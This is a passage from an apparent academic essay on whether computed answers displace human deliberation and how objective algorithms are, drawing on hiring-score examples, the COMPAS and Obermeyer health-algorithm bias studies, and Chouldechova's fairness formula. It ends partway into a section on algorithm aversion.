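Weizenbaum's distinction fits a chess program, which searches for winning moves and cannot consider whether a father should let his daughter win. It fits current language models less well. A manager can ask one whether a hiring target makes sense, and it can list objections and suggest a different target. In a 1985 interview quoted by Today in Science History, Weizenbaum said that computers cannot in principle ask questions about values. As a claim about what computers can produce, this is no longer true.

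A defender of Smith can answer that producing objections is not the same as being committed to anything. That may be right, but it changes the second premise from a claim about calculation to one about commitment and responsibility, which no test of performance would settle. A more practical defence of the premise is that even if a model can criticise an aim, someone has to ask it to, and an organisation that has bought software to rank applicants will mostly use it for that.

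Trufanova (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application*, gives a medical example of how an automated calculation can leave out a goal. An AI assistant calculates that amputating a patient's whole leg gives a 90% chance of saving them from sepsis, and that amputating only the toes gives a lower chance. A surgeon might still choose to amputate only the toes, knowing how losing a leg would affect the patient's life.

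This end is easy to put back into the calculation. Suppose the smaller operation has an 80% chance of success, failure means death, and the patient values life without the leg at some fraction *v* of life with it. The smaller operation is then better if

0.8 > 0.9*v*,

which is true whenever *v* is below about 0.89. A program can do this sum, but somebody has to supply *v*, and the patient has a better claim to do so than the surgeon or the software. The program could estimate *v* from surveys of other patients, but then someone has decided to treat this patient as average. Trufanova concludes that only a human should make such decisions. The example supports the weaker conclusion that one of the numbers has to come from a human.

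In MIT Sloan Management Review, the management scholars Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum describe judgement as drawing on imagination, reflection and empathy as well as reasoning, and as taking account of social and historical context. Judgement therefore has a moral side. They argue that people who habitually replace it with calculation may start to treat the "correct" result as the "right" one.

Moor had already imagined such a case, in which a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only worked out which 20% of the staff have the least seniority. The list may be correct, but it doesn't bear on whether the company should dismiss a fifth of its workers. Moser and her colleagues go further and say that relying on calculation could change morality fundamentally and perhaps irreversibly. Testing this prediction about culture would take evidence of how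 moral views change over many years.

### How a hiring score can replace its aim

The third premise needs a mechanism, since it isn't obvious why answering one question should stop people from asking another. Dariusz Jemielniak (2026) describes several mechanisms in *The Optimization Trap* that can work together in an organisation. An invented shop chain that wants to "hire the best people" shows how they could.

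The chain buys software that scores applicants. To identify good ones, the software needs an outcome from the chain's records to predict, and the data team chooses whether an employee stayed for two years. This is an imperfect proxy for being good at the job, because people also stay when they have nowhere better to go. The choice also settles how far the chain prefers steady employees to brilliant ones who soon leave, which is a question about ends. If the team chose the measure because the data were already available, the chain has settled that question without discussing it.

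A defender of the software could fairly reply that before the chain bought it, each shop manager had a private idea of a good employee and never had to state it. Now someone has to write the aim down, perhaps for the first time, and other people can object to it. Aleksandra Przegalinska (2026), in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, a response to Jemielniak, makes a related point about decisions rather than aims, which is that algorithmic systems have in some documented cases made an organisation's patterns of decision visible, so that people could audit and compare them. But stating an aim helps only if the right people see it. The policymakers in Denver named the aims themselves, whereas a shop manager can't object to a target that only the data team knows.

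The score then becomes the default. In Jemielniak's example, a candidate scores 73 out of 100, which seems more rigorous than a recruiter's gut feeling even if the model behind it rests on contested assumptions. The chain decides to interview everybody who scores above 70. A recruiter with 400 applications starts at the top of the list, and would do so even if they thought the software was mediocre.

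Next, departures from the score come to need a justification. Suppose a recruiter prefers an applicant who scored 62 to the one who scored 73. Choosing the first means writing a memo, and if the hire fails, the memo has the recruiter's name on it. Say a failed hire costs the recruiter 10 points of reputation after a departure from the score but only 2 points after following it. The recruiter thinks the higher-scoring applicant has a 30% chance of failing and the lower-scoring one a 10% chance. The expected costs are

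- following the score: 0.3 × 2 = 0.6
- departing from it: 0.1 × 10 = 1.0

So the recruiter follows the score, despite believing that the other applicant is only a third as likely to fail. Nobody in this example has faith in the machine. The incentives alone produce self-sufficient decision-making, without digital scientism.

Admirers of Meehl would say that the chain is right to make overriding the formula difficult, because people who override formulas have a poor record. This is a strong argument when the recruiter disputes the forecast. But the recruiter may accept that an applicant will probably leave within two years and still want to hire her because she could improve the shop in one. The recruiter is then objecting to the target, and the record of formulas in prediction is irrelevant to that objection. Using the same memo for both kinds of objection would discourage both. The chain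 could instead discourage recruiters from second-guessing the forecast and invite them to question the target.

Finally, managers stop discussing the aim. At each quarterly review, they check how well the score predicts who will stay, and they adjust the model until it does better. The improving figures give them no reason to ask whether they still want people who stay, even if the chain has since opened a different kind of shop. Employees who were denied a promotion because of their score have the most reason to raise the matter, but Jemielniak observes that it is hard for them to argue against the score because the employer presents it as a measurement and not as an argument. Trufanova quotes the philosopher Natalia Yastreb on the general pattern, in which something meant to help with tasks "begins to change the tasks themselves".

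Software can also apply criteria that nobody chose. Trufanova describes a scenario from the philosopher Uwe Peters in which a recruitment system infers from an applicant's data that they are politically conservative and rejects them because few conservatives have worked at the company. A human recruiter would probably not have known the applicant's politics.

All this shows how displacement can happen, but not how often, and organisations sometimes reverse course. In Trufanova's account, the payments company Klarna replaced staff with chatbots, began to lose dissatisfied customers, and started hiring people again. It also made it a priority to let any customer deal with a human if they wanted to. But Klarna's customers could leave, which cost it money. Rejected job applicants and people who depend on public services have no such power. Jemielniak cites Virginia Eubanks's research on automated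 American welfare systems that refused people who clearly qualified, and gives the example of a homeless applicant who has no fixed address to enter on the form. Displacement therefore seems most likely where the people harmed by a bad target cannot go elsewhere.

### Which questions scientists ask

In science, choosing ends largely means choosing which questions to study and what counts as an adequate answer. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI tools could narrow both choices without scientists noticing. They examine proposals to use AI to digest the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data and review papers. They also describe three illusions that scientists who trust these tools are vulnerable to.

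Messeri and Crockett warn first of an illusion of explanatory depth. A scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may think they understand it, but a model can predict well while bearing little relation to the process that produced the data. The second is an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit AI tools. The third is an illusion of objectivity, the belief that a tool has no standpoint or can represent every standpoint.

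The illusion of exploratory breadth is closest to the third premise. A field's interests can shift without anyone deciding to abandon the neglected questions, because scientists find other questions quicker to answer and easier to publish on. Messeri and Crockett give a precedent from social science. When online studies became popular, researchers came to use questionnaires about people's own behaviour more than direct measures of it, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

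This is good evidence that a convenient method can change what people study. But it didn't involve AI, which suggests that convenience causes much of the displacement, whether or not a machine supplies the answer. Some experimental evidence also suggests that people mistake available knowledge for their own. Participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well said they understood it better too, although nobody had explained it to them. Experiments on how AI affects people's own thinking address this more directly.

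Messeri and Crockett don't expect better models to remove the danger, since it comes from how scientists place their trust and choose their questions. More convincing tools might make it worse. They accept that some uses carry little risk, such as having AI write code that a scientist could have written anyway.

Messeri and Crockett's account of the history of science complicates the comparison with human researchers. For a long time scientists came from similar backgrounds and mistook their shared standpoint for a neutral one, and the mistake became visible only as different people joined them. Scientists were therefore narrowing the questions they asked long before they had AI. Messeri and Crockett present the possibility that AI could undo a fairly recent improvement as a risk to guard against, without claiming to have measured it.

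### Decisions nobody answers for

Deliberation also requires someone people can ask for reasons. Trufanova fears a new kind of technocracy, in which technical systems rather than experts make the decisions and nobody is responsible for them. If an AI system makes a mistake, people treat it as a malfunction. She cites the philosopher Tatiana Leshkevich's example of a bank that refuses a loan because of its model's output, which leaves the applicant with no one to blame.

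Like Ryan, Trufanova holds that AI systems cannot bear responsibility, in her case because they do not act on their own reasoning and free will. When an organisation hands a decision to a system, no one is responsible for it unless a person keeps that responsibility. She therefore wants AI to have only an "advisory vote", with human experts deciding anything that seriously affects people's lives or freedom. She also cites examples of unreliable chatbots, which date quickly, but her argument about responsibility doesn't depend on them.

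Responsibility can get lost in a large bureaucracy without computers, and the law can assign it to someone whatever technology is involved. Trufanova cites UNESCO's recommendation that it should always be possible to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. A bank could be liable for every wrongful refusal its model produces.

This would address technocracy as Trufanova describes it, but not necessarily the displacement of deliberation. The bank might pay compensation for each mistake, treat it as a business cost, and never discuss what its lending is for. Requiring a person to sign off on each refusal would not guarantee that discussion either, and Trufanova warns against decisions that an AI makes and a human routinely approves. Whether legal duties of human review work better is a separate question.

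### Does the argument idealise people?

Jemielniak argues that AI often makes organisations less rational even as it improves their predictions. He relies on two ideas from the study of organisations. Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality" is the observation that people decide with limited time and information, and settle for what is good enough. The "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen describes organisations that often discover their goals only in the course of deciding and acting.

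The garbage can model matters most here because it challenges the idea of settling aims at a yearly meeting and automating the rest. Suppose a panel at the shop chain disagrees about two applicants and realises during the argument that it values patience with customers above speed at the till. If a score had decided between the applicants, the panel would not have argued or learned this. The management researchers Sirkka Jarvenpaa and Liisa Välikangas are also interested in what staff learn by debating and solving problems together. According to Texas McCombs' *Being Smart About Smart Tech*, they ask whether smart technology is making organisations less intelligent in this sense.

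Przegalinska, who works at Jemielniak's university, accepts that the mechanisms he describes are real but objects, among other things, that he attributes to organisations a "widespread faith" that AI necessarily produces better decisions without naming anyone who holds it. The researchers he cites are mostly critics of AI, and she points to a large literature based on the view that AI systems need scrutiny and human oversight. She allows that he may be right about sales material and enthusiastic managers.

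Her objection is fair as a description of researchers, but it barely weakens the displacement argument. Managers, not researchers, buy hiring software, and the recruiter in the shop chain followed the score without believing in it.

Her other main objection is stronger. Jemielniak compares AI with organisations that reflect on their premises, but Przegalinska argues that real organisations often don't. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön found that organisations tend to respond to errors by changing their behaviour but not their norms. Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster showed how human routines can keep people from recognising that something is going wrong. Even the garbage can model describes organisations that make bad decisions for political reasons. Przegalinska adds that Simon was himself a leading AI researcher interested in how computers could extend human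 reasoning.

So the word "stop" in the third premise needs evidence about what people were doing before. *Making Choices Rational* gives a further reason for doubt, since it traces the decision models in both AI and organisational theory to older ideas of a decision as a calculation towards specific ends. If managers already thought of decisions in this way, they did not learn to do so from software. Weizenbaum, quoted by Berry, similarly wrote that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" earlier pressures towards a mechanical view of people.

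Still, amplifying a fault can matter a great deal. Forty shop managers with unexamined ideas of a good employee will make different mistakes, and an applicant whom one of them rejects can try another shop. A single score applies one unexamined idea to every applicant. The score may also be hard to remove. Nicholas Carr's post *Eliza's world* quotes Weizenbaum's warning that bringing computers into a complex activity may be "an irreversible commitment", because the rest of the structure comes to depend on them. Klarna managed to go back, but only about a year had passed.

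Some management writers think AI can also help organisations to rethink their goals. The Journal of Management Studies paper *Rethinking artificial intelligence from an entity to an organizing capability* argues that AI can change how goals are defined, for instance by revealing new patterns. The shop chain might learn from its data that customers return to the shops with the most patient staff. If the managers then discuss what kind of shop they want to run, the software has prompted the discussion that critics fear it will end. If they simply add a patience score to the target, they have changed the goal without deliberating.

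### Which premises survive

The first premise still holds if it applies to institutions over time and not to every decision they make. A pharmacist doesn't need to reconsider the purpose of medicine before filling each prescription. The remaining dispute is over how often individual cases should lead an institution to reconsider its ends, and the garbage can model suggests that this should happen more often than a yearly meeting allows.

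The second premise is true of any system that scores people against a fixed target, including most of the formulas in Meehl's tradition. It is false of AI in general if it means that no system can produce criticism of an aim. The premise is easier to defend as the claim that people should have final authority over aims, even if a machine can discuss them well. Moor and Weizenbaum could both have accepted that claim, but it is about who ought to decide and doesn't follow from the nature of calculation.

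The third premise is not true in every case, since the Denver council began its calculation by discussing goals. It is plausible as a tendency, but largely untested. A good test would follow similar organisations for several years, only some of which adopt a scoring system, and count how often each one debates or changes its criteria. Neither Jemielniak nor Przegalinska reports such a comparison, and Przegalinska says the evidence is mixed on whether organisations learn better or worse with algorithms.

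Relying on a computed answer displaces deliberation about a decision's goals only if people had been discussing those goals and the system gives them a reason to stop. If an institution never discussed them, there was no deliberation to displace, though a precise score may make the omission harder to notice.

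## Whether an algorithm's output is objective

The objectivity claim is that a computed answer is more objective than a human one, but "objective" has several meanings. Suppose a program gives a prisoner a risk score of 7 out of 10 before a parole hearing. People who call the score objective may mean that it is

- true to the facts, because people who score 7 reoffend about as often as the program predicts
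- free of personal discretion, because no official's mood or opinion could change it
- neutral between values, because it doesn't favour safety over liberty, or one group over another
- the same for everyone, because any prisoner with the same record would get a 7.

A score can be objective in one of these senses and not in another. A rule that gives a score of 7 to every prisoner born on a Tuesday leaves nothing to discretion and treats them all alike, but the score predicts nothing. A radiologist's reading of a scan can be correct even though it depends on her trained eye. So if a court replaces a judge's hunch with a program, it removes some discretion but still has to find out whether the program is accurate and whose interests it favours.

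### Mechanical objectivity

People use "objective" to describe things as different as reliable results and emotional detachment. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) argues that the word has this range because the modern concept mixes several ideas with separate histories. The paper traces one of them, mechanical objectivity, which means following a fixed procedure that leaves no room for personal judgement. Its evidence comes from scientific atlases, the books of pictures that teach scientists what a normal liver or a typical cloud looks like.

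Early makers of scientific atlases were proud of their judgement. They looked at many specimens and drew a typical or ideal one, leaving out the peculiarities of individual plants or skeletons. But different scientists idealised in different ways, and their pictures sometimes contradicted each other. In the 19th century, scientists increasingly tried to keep their own judgement out of their images by using photographs and self-recording instruments. They admired machines partly for what Daston and Galison call "freedom from will", since a machine has no favourite theory that could distort what it records.

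Excluding discretion could leave errors in scientific images and make them less useful. Galison's *Algorists Dream of Objectivity* describes scientists who left the yellow edge on a microscope image although they knew that the lens had caused it. A blurry black-and-white photograph of a dissected corpse was more objective than an artist's coloured drawing, in the sense of being free of discretion. But it was less useful to a medical student, because the drawing could show the anatomy better.

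Galison's "algorists" are people who think that human judgement violates objectivity and is therefore unscientific. One of his examples is Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey who led the development of a risk tool for courts. In a 2014 talk, she said that judges have the best intentions but decide subjectively, and that subjective decisions are often wrong. This moves from objectivity as the absence of personal judgement to objectivity as accuracy. Judges do use discretion, but whether they are often wrong is a separate question that needs evidence. Milgram still expected judges to apply their own judgement to the tool's measure of risk, and did not want the tool to decide alone.

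Galison also criticises Grove and Meehl's review of 136 studies for equating science with mechanical procedure. This is a fair objection to some of their language, but their main argument was that formulas had predicted more accurately than clinicians. That argument is about being true to the facts, and it would have failed if the clinicians had predicted better.

His counterexamples come from the sciences of the 1930s and 1940s. Trained observers sorted the spectra of stars more accurately and consistently than any rule could, and doctors read brain recordings better than early automatic analysis did. Software has improved greatly since then, so these cases are weak evidence about whether experts would still do better today. But they show that scientists gave up a mechanical procedure when a less mechanical one worked better. Daston and Galison's *Objectivity* (2007) treats trained judgement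 as an ideal in its own right, alongside mechanical objectivity and the older ideal of truth to nature.

### Why institutions under suspicion turn to numbers

If a fixed procedure isn't always more accurate, its popularity needs another explanation. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers*, and again in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), that people insist on impersonal rules when they don't trust whoever would otherwise decide.

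Income tax is his everyday example. A government could ask citizens to contribute their fair share, or let wise accountants decide what each person owes. The accountants might do a better job than the tax code, but people would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So governments write thousands of rules instead.

Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. It worked within a patronage system, and the congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. Railways and electricity companies, which did not want to compete with public waterways and dams, attacked the Corps's estimates in detail. The Corps had to explain how it predicted the freight on a canal and what interest rate it assumed.

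A worse dispute arose over a dam on the Kings River in California. The government had decided to give the project to the Corps if most of the benefit came from flood control, and to a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, if most of it came from irrigation. Each agency calculated benefits by its own method, and the two methods gave contradictory answers. The dispute lasted more than a decade, and officials concluded that they needed uniform methods to avoid another.

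The uniform methods gave everyone the same answer only because people had agreed on how to calculate it. They appealed mainly because they could end a dispute, which they could do without being more accurate than either agency's old method. For the same reason, a court accused of prejudice has a motive to adopt a risk score even if the score predicts no better than its judges.

The suspicion may also be justified. When a congressman wants a dam for his district, there is good reason to have a rule, and a crude rule can be better than favouritism. Porter adds that such rules never remove judgement entirely. Accountants make many judgements while appearing to do only routine sums, and usually only another expert can tell when they have broken the rules.

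### The choices inside a risk score

People make most of the judgements in a risk score before anyone uses it. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 based partly on a questionnaire. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, where the scores mainly informed decisions about release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains how ProPublica compared the scores with what those people later did.

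Someone has to choose the target, the outcome that an algorithm predicts. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, said the score predicts a new offence within two years. But nobody has a record of every offence, so the reporters used new arrests as a proxy, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. Suppose 500 people commit a crime in each of two neighbourhoods of equal size, and the police arrest 400 of them in one and 200 in the other. A program that predicts arrests perfectly will rate the first neighbourhood twice as risky, although people in both commit crimes at the same rate.

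The developer also chooses which past cases the program learns from. Collecting more data is a common remedy for bias, but the philosopher Christine Susienka points out in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that this doesn't help if the injustice is widespread. A program is more likely to learn a pattern of discrimination when that pattern is more common.

Someone then decides which facts about a person may count. Galison asks whether a sentencing program should consider education, income or what a person has read, and notes that an address can be a proxy for race. Leaving out a fact such as sex also has consequences. ProPublica found that 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe had a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Scoring both sexes on one scale treated them the same but overstated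 the women's risk, so here "the same for everyone" conflicts with "true to the facts".

Finally, a court needs a threshold above which it treats people as high risk, and this depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that failing to flag a future reoffender is *c* times as bad as flagging someone who would not reoffend. For a person whose probability of reoffending is *p*, the expected harm of not flagging is *pc*, and the expected harm of flagging is 1 − *p*. Flagging does less harm when

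*p* > 1/(1 + *c*).

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) mentions estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. At 2.6, a court should flag everyone whose risk of reoffending is above about 28%, and at 15, everyone above about 6%. Someone who thinks wrongly flagging a person is ten times as bad as missing a reoffender would set the threshold at about 91%. People with these three views could use the same program and agree about every probability, but still flag different defendants.

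*(Non)-neutrality of science and algorithms* argues that no technical progress could remove such choices from an algorithm. That seems right, but a measure that involves choices can still be accurate. Somebody chose the Celsius scale, and thermometers that use it are still reliable. An algorithm's output becomes misleading when people choose one target and then use the output as if it measured another.

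### Health costs in place of health needs

A widely used American health algorithm shows how much an algorithm's output can depend on the target it is trained to predict. Hospitals and insurers used it to find patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, they apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one academic hospital.

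The algorithm predicted, without using race, how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and diabetes than white patients with the same score.

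Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5%, for example, actual costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The scores were misleading about illness because less money was spent on Black patients who were just as ill. Their care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poorer patients can find it harder to get to a doctor, even with insurance, and Obermeyer and colleagues also discuss discrimination and distrust of the health system as possible reasons.

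In a simulation, the team replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. It is the study's most famous result, but the simulation used information about patients' actual illnesses that no program could have had in advance. The team made a more realistic comparison by training new algorithms on the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm was trained to predict cost, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

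Predicting cost was a reasonable choice, because the programme was partly meant to save money and insurers record costs far more precisely than anyone can measure health. The new algorithms also performed fairly similarly on each other's targets. The patients rated highest-risk by the algorithm that predicted cost accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those rated highest-risk by the algorithm that predicted chronic conditions. The hospital could test how accurately it was predicting each target, but it still had to decide how much weight the programme should give to saving money and how much to helping the sickest patients.

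### When two measures of fairness conflict

Even with a perfect target, a score can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 50% will reoffend, and in group B, 20% will. In both groups, a program flags 60% of the people who will reoffend as high risk, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. But it also flags 40% of the people in group A who won't reoffend, compared with 10% in group B.

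| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Total flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the program flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. This can happen even if the program is not given anyone's group.

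Chouldechova gives the general formula:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *p* is the share of the group who reoffend.

To see why the formula holds, start with the number of reoffenders for every non-reoffender, which is *p*/(1 − *p*). The program flags a fraction 1 − FNR of these reoffenders. For each one it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend, which here means two for every three. Multiplying the three terms gives the number of wrongly flagged people per non-reoffender:

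- group A: 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4
- group B: 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.1

If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program whose flags are equally reliable for both groups cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both.

A court could bring group A's false positive rate down to 10% by randomly ignoring three out of every four flags in that group. It would then wrongly flag only 50 people in group A, but it would catch just 75 of the group's 500 reoffenders, compared with 120 of 200 in group B. Or it could raise group B's false positive rate to 40%, the same as group A's, by wrongly flagging another 240 people. Only 27% of flags in group B would then be correct.

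Better prediction makes the conflict smaller. If 90% of flagged people reoffended and the program flagged 90% of reoffenders, the false positive rates would be 10% and 2.5%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points instead of 30. But predicting what people will do is hard. ProPublica estimated that, given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, COMPAS put the reoffender in the higher risk category about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

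### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica concluded in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants as low risk.

Northpointe replied that a higher rating meant much the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, and ProPublica's own figures supported this. Among defendants COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, an academic response, also concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown that the tool was racially biased.

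Chouldechova's formula explains how both sides could cite correct figures. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With these rates and ProPublica's other figures, the formula gives false positive rates of about 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica found. Any tool equally reliable for both groups would have produced some imbalance of this kind.

Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as high risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the gap in false positives was starker at the company's preferred cut-off, and Chouldechova likewise found a considerable imbalance at a higher cut-off. In *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) later found a data-processing error that had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changed the estimates of how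 reliable a flag was, but hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates behind the charge of bias.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the judge's or the defendant's perspective should take priority. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to flag them anyway. ProPublica quoted the view that the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. The formula shows that a score generally can't be unbiased from both perspectives, but it doesn't determine which one a court should choose. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

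The effect of these errors also depends on what the court does with a flag. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which flagged defendants get a longer penalty. The difference between two groups' average penalties is then the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in how often the tool flags them. If a flag adds ten months, people who would never have reoffended serve an average of four extra months in group A and one in group B. If a flag leads to extra support instead, the same errors mean that group A gets more help.

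ProPublica measured reoffending by arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the true difference in reoffending between the groups is smaller than the difference between 51% and 39%. The formula would still be correct, but COMPAS would be equally reliable for both groups only in predicting arrests.

### Answers from language models

A language model may give different people different answers to the same question, because it usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. Its answers also depend on how the user words the question. Suppose a social worker asks a model whether it is safe to send a child home, and then whether there is enough evidence to keep the child away. The first question puts the burden of proof on the parents and the second puts it on the state, so the model might reasonably answer no to both out of caution, which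 would support opposite decisions.

Developers also influence a model's answers through training and through instructions that users never see. Susienka gives the example of the image generator that Google released in its Gemini system in February 2024. Earlier image generators had tended to produce stereotypes, so Google added hidden instructions that favoured diversity. When users asked for German soldiers in 1943 uniforms, the system drew a racially diverse group. Google said it had failed to allow for cases that clearly should not show a range of people.

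Removing the instructions would not have made the system neutral. Without them, a request for pictures of scientists would probably have produced mostly white men, because most historical images of famous scientists show white men. A developer has to decide whether such pictures should reflect the past, the profession today or an ideal of who could be a scientist. Another company can decide differently, and any company can change its instructions or vary them by country without users noticing.

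The older image generators and Gemini are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. But more capable models still involve these choices, because better predictions don't determine what a picture of a scientist is for.

An organisation can measure some of this variation before it relies on a model. It could submit the same 50 cases, in several wordings, to models from several developers and count how often the recommendation changes. Like a noise audit of human staff, this test would miss any error that all the models share. Shared errors are a real risk if the models learned from much of the same text.

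### Objectivity as ideology

De Ruvo (2025), in *Algorithmic Objectivity as Ideology*, argues that the idea of algorithmic objectivity is ideological and helps to create a "structural reflexivity deficit", in which people don't recognise when large technology companies are exercising power. A ranking or a score appears to be a fact about the world, although a company decided what to rank and why. De Ruvo concludes that digital ethics should pay attention to who holds power.

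Susienka gives a simpler account, in which the illusion arises mainly from distance. Programmers, people who label data and managers all make choices that the person reading the output doesn't see. In her example, a bank may prefer to turn away some reliable borrowers to avoid a few bad ones, rather than judge applicants as accurately as possible. An applicant who sees only "high risk" will mistake the bank's interest for a fact about themselves.

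This could happen without anyone intending to deceive, and it is easier to test than De Ruvo's wider claim that belief in objectivity makes people less able to notice power. Researchers could show people the same score with and without an explanation of how the bank set its threshold, then ask them whether the refusal was a matter of fact. Testing De Ruvo's claim would require evidence about how people think outside any one decision.

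Porter's history also complicates the link between objectivity and power. The Army engineers adopted strict methods because stronger rivals were attacking them, and American accountants had to stop offering opinions because regulators didn't trust their judgment. Porter agrees that cost-benefit rules helped officials contain public debate, but denies that the rules created a new anti-democratic elite. The engineers had to explain their interest rates to hostile railways. A technology company that keeps its methods secret avoids this kind of scrutiny, and a defendant may have no right to see the program that rated them.

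Susienka's main argument, which doesn't depend on the illusion, is that some decisions about a person's life need a human to take responsibility for them, even if the AI would reach the correct answer.

### Whether an algorithm is easier to correct

Defenders of algorithms can accept that scores contain value judgements and reply, as they might about the hiring software, that human decision-makers make the same judgements without stating them. A developer has to write down a program's target and threshold, so people can inspect, test and change them.

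The health algorithm is good evidence for this reply. After finding the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then changed the model's target from cost to a combination of cost and health, keeping the inputs and the rest of the model the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

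The doctors in the same study corrected much less. They could decide which patients with fairly high scores should join the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

Human decisions can be audited too. The New York bail study used court records to find patterns in judges' errors. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, suggest sending health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a detail such as a name, and comparing the treatments they recommend. But this takes many professionals and a convincing pretext, whereas a researcher with access to a program can run a million such pairs overnight. A developer's correction to a program also applies to every later case, while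 a hospital that finds prejudice among its doctors has to change each doctor's habits.

Researchers often struggle to get the access they need to check an algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that it was unusual for them to see an algorithm's inputs, its target and the eventual outcomes, because companies usually keep such tools private. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, and it still had to reconstruct people's criminal histories by matching names and dates of birth. Galison compares secret court algorithms with the photographic film that physicists used to record particles after the Second World War. Kodak and Ilford would not reveal what the film contained, so the physicists could never be fully confident that they understood what they were measuring, though they had less to lose than a defendant does.

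Even when people could audit a tool, they don't always do so. A 2013 review of 19 American risk tools, cited by Larson and colleagues, found that most had been validated in only one or two studies in the United States, often by the people who had developed them. An undetected fault in a program also affects more people than one doctor's prejudice does, because a program's faults, like its corrections, reach everyone it is used on.

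Publishing the code would be of limited help. Susienka points out that most people could not read it and would depend on a regulator or watchdog to interpret it. If a developer keeps updating a model, an audit may also describe a version that no longer exists.

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. The health algorithm would have passed a test of whether it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, and its bias became visible only when researchers compared how sick the patients were. Northpointe and ProPublica audited the same COMPAS scores by different standards. Northpointe checked whether Black and white defendants flagged as high risk reoffended at similar rates, and found no bias. ProPublica found substantial bias when it checked how often defendants who did not reoffend had been flagged.

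## How far people trust AI, and what it does to their thinking

Critics of digital scientism often assume that people trust AI more every year and already trust it too much. Researchers can show that trust is growing only by asking people the same question over several years. To show that it is excessive, they have to know how accurate the AI is and how well people would do without it.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

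For some years the best-known research suggested that people trust algorithms too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how well real students had done, and learned that a statistical model had the same information.

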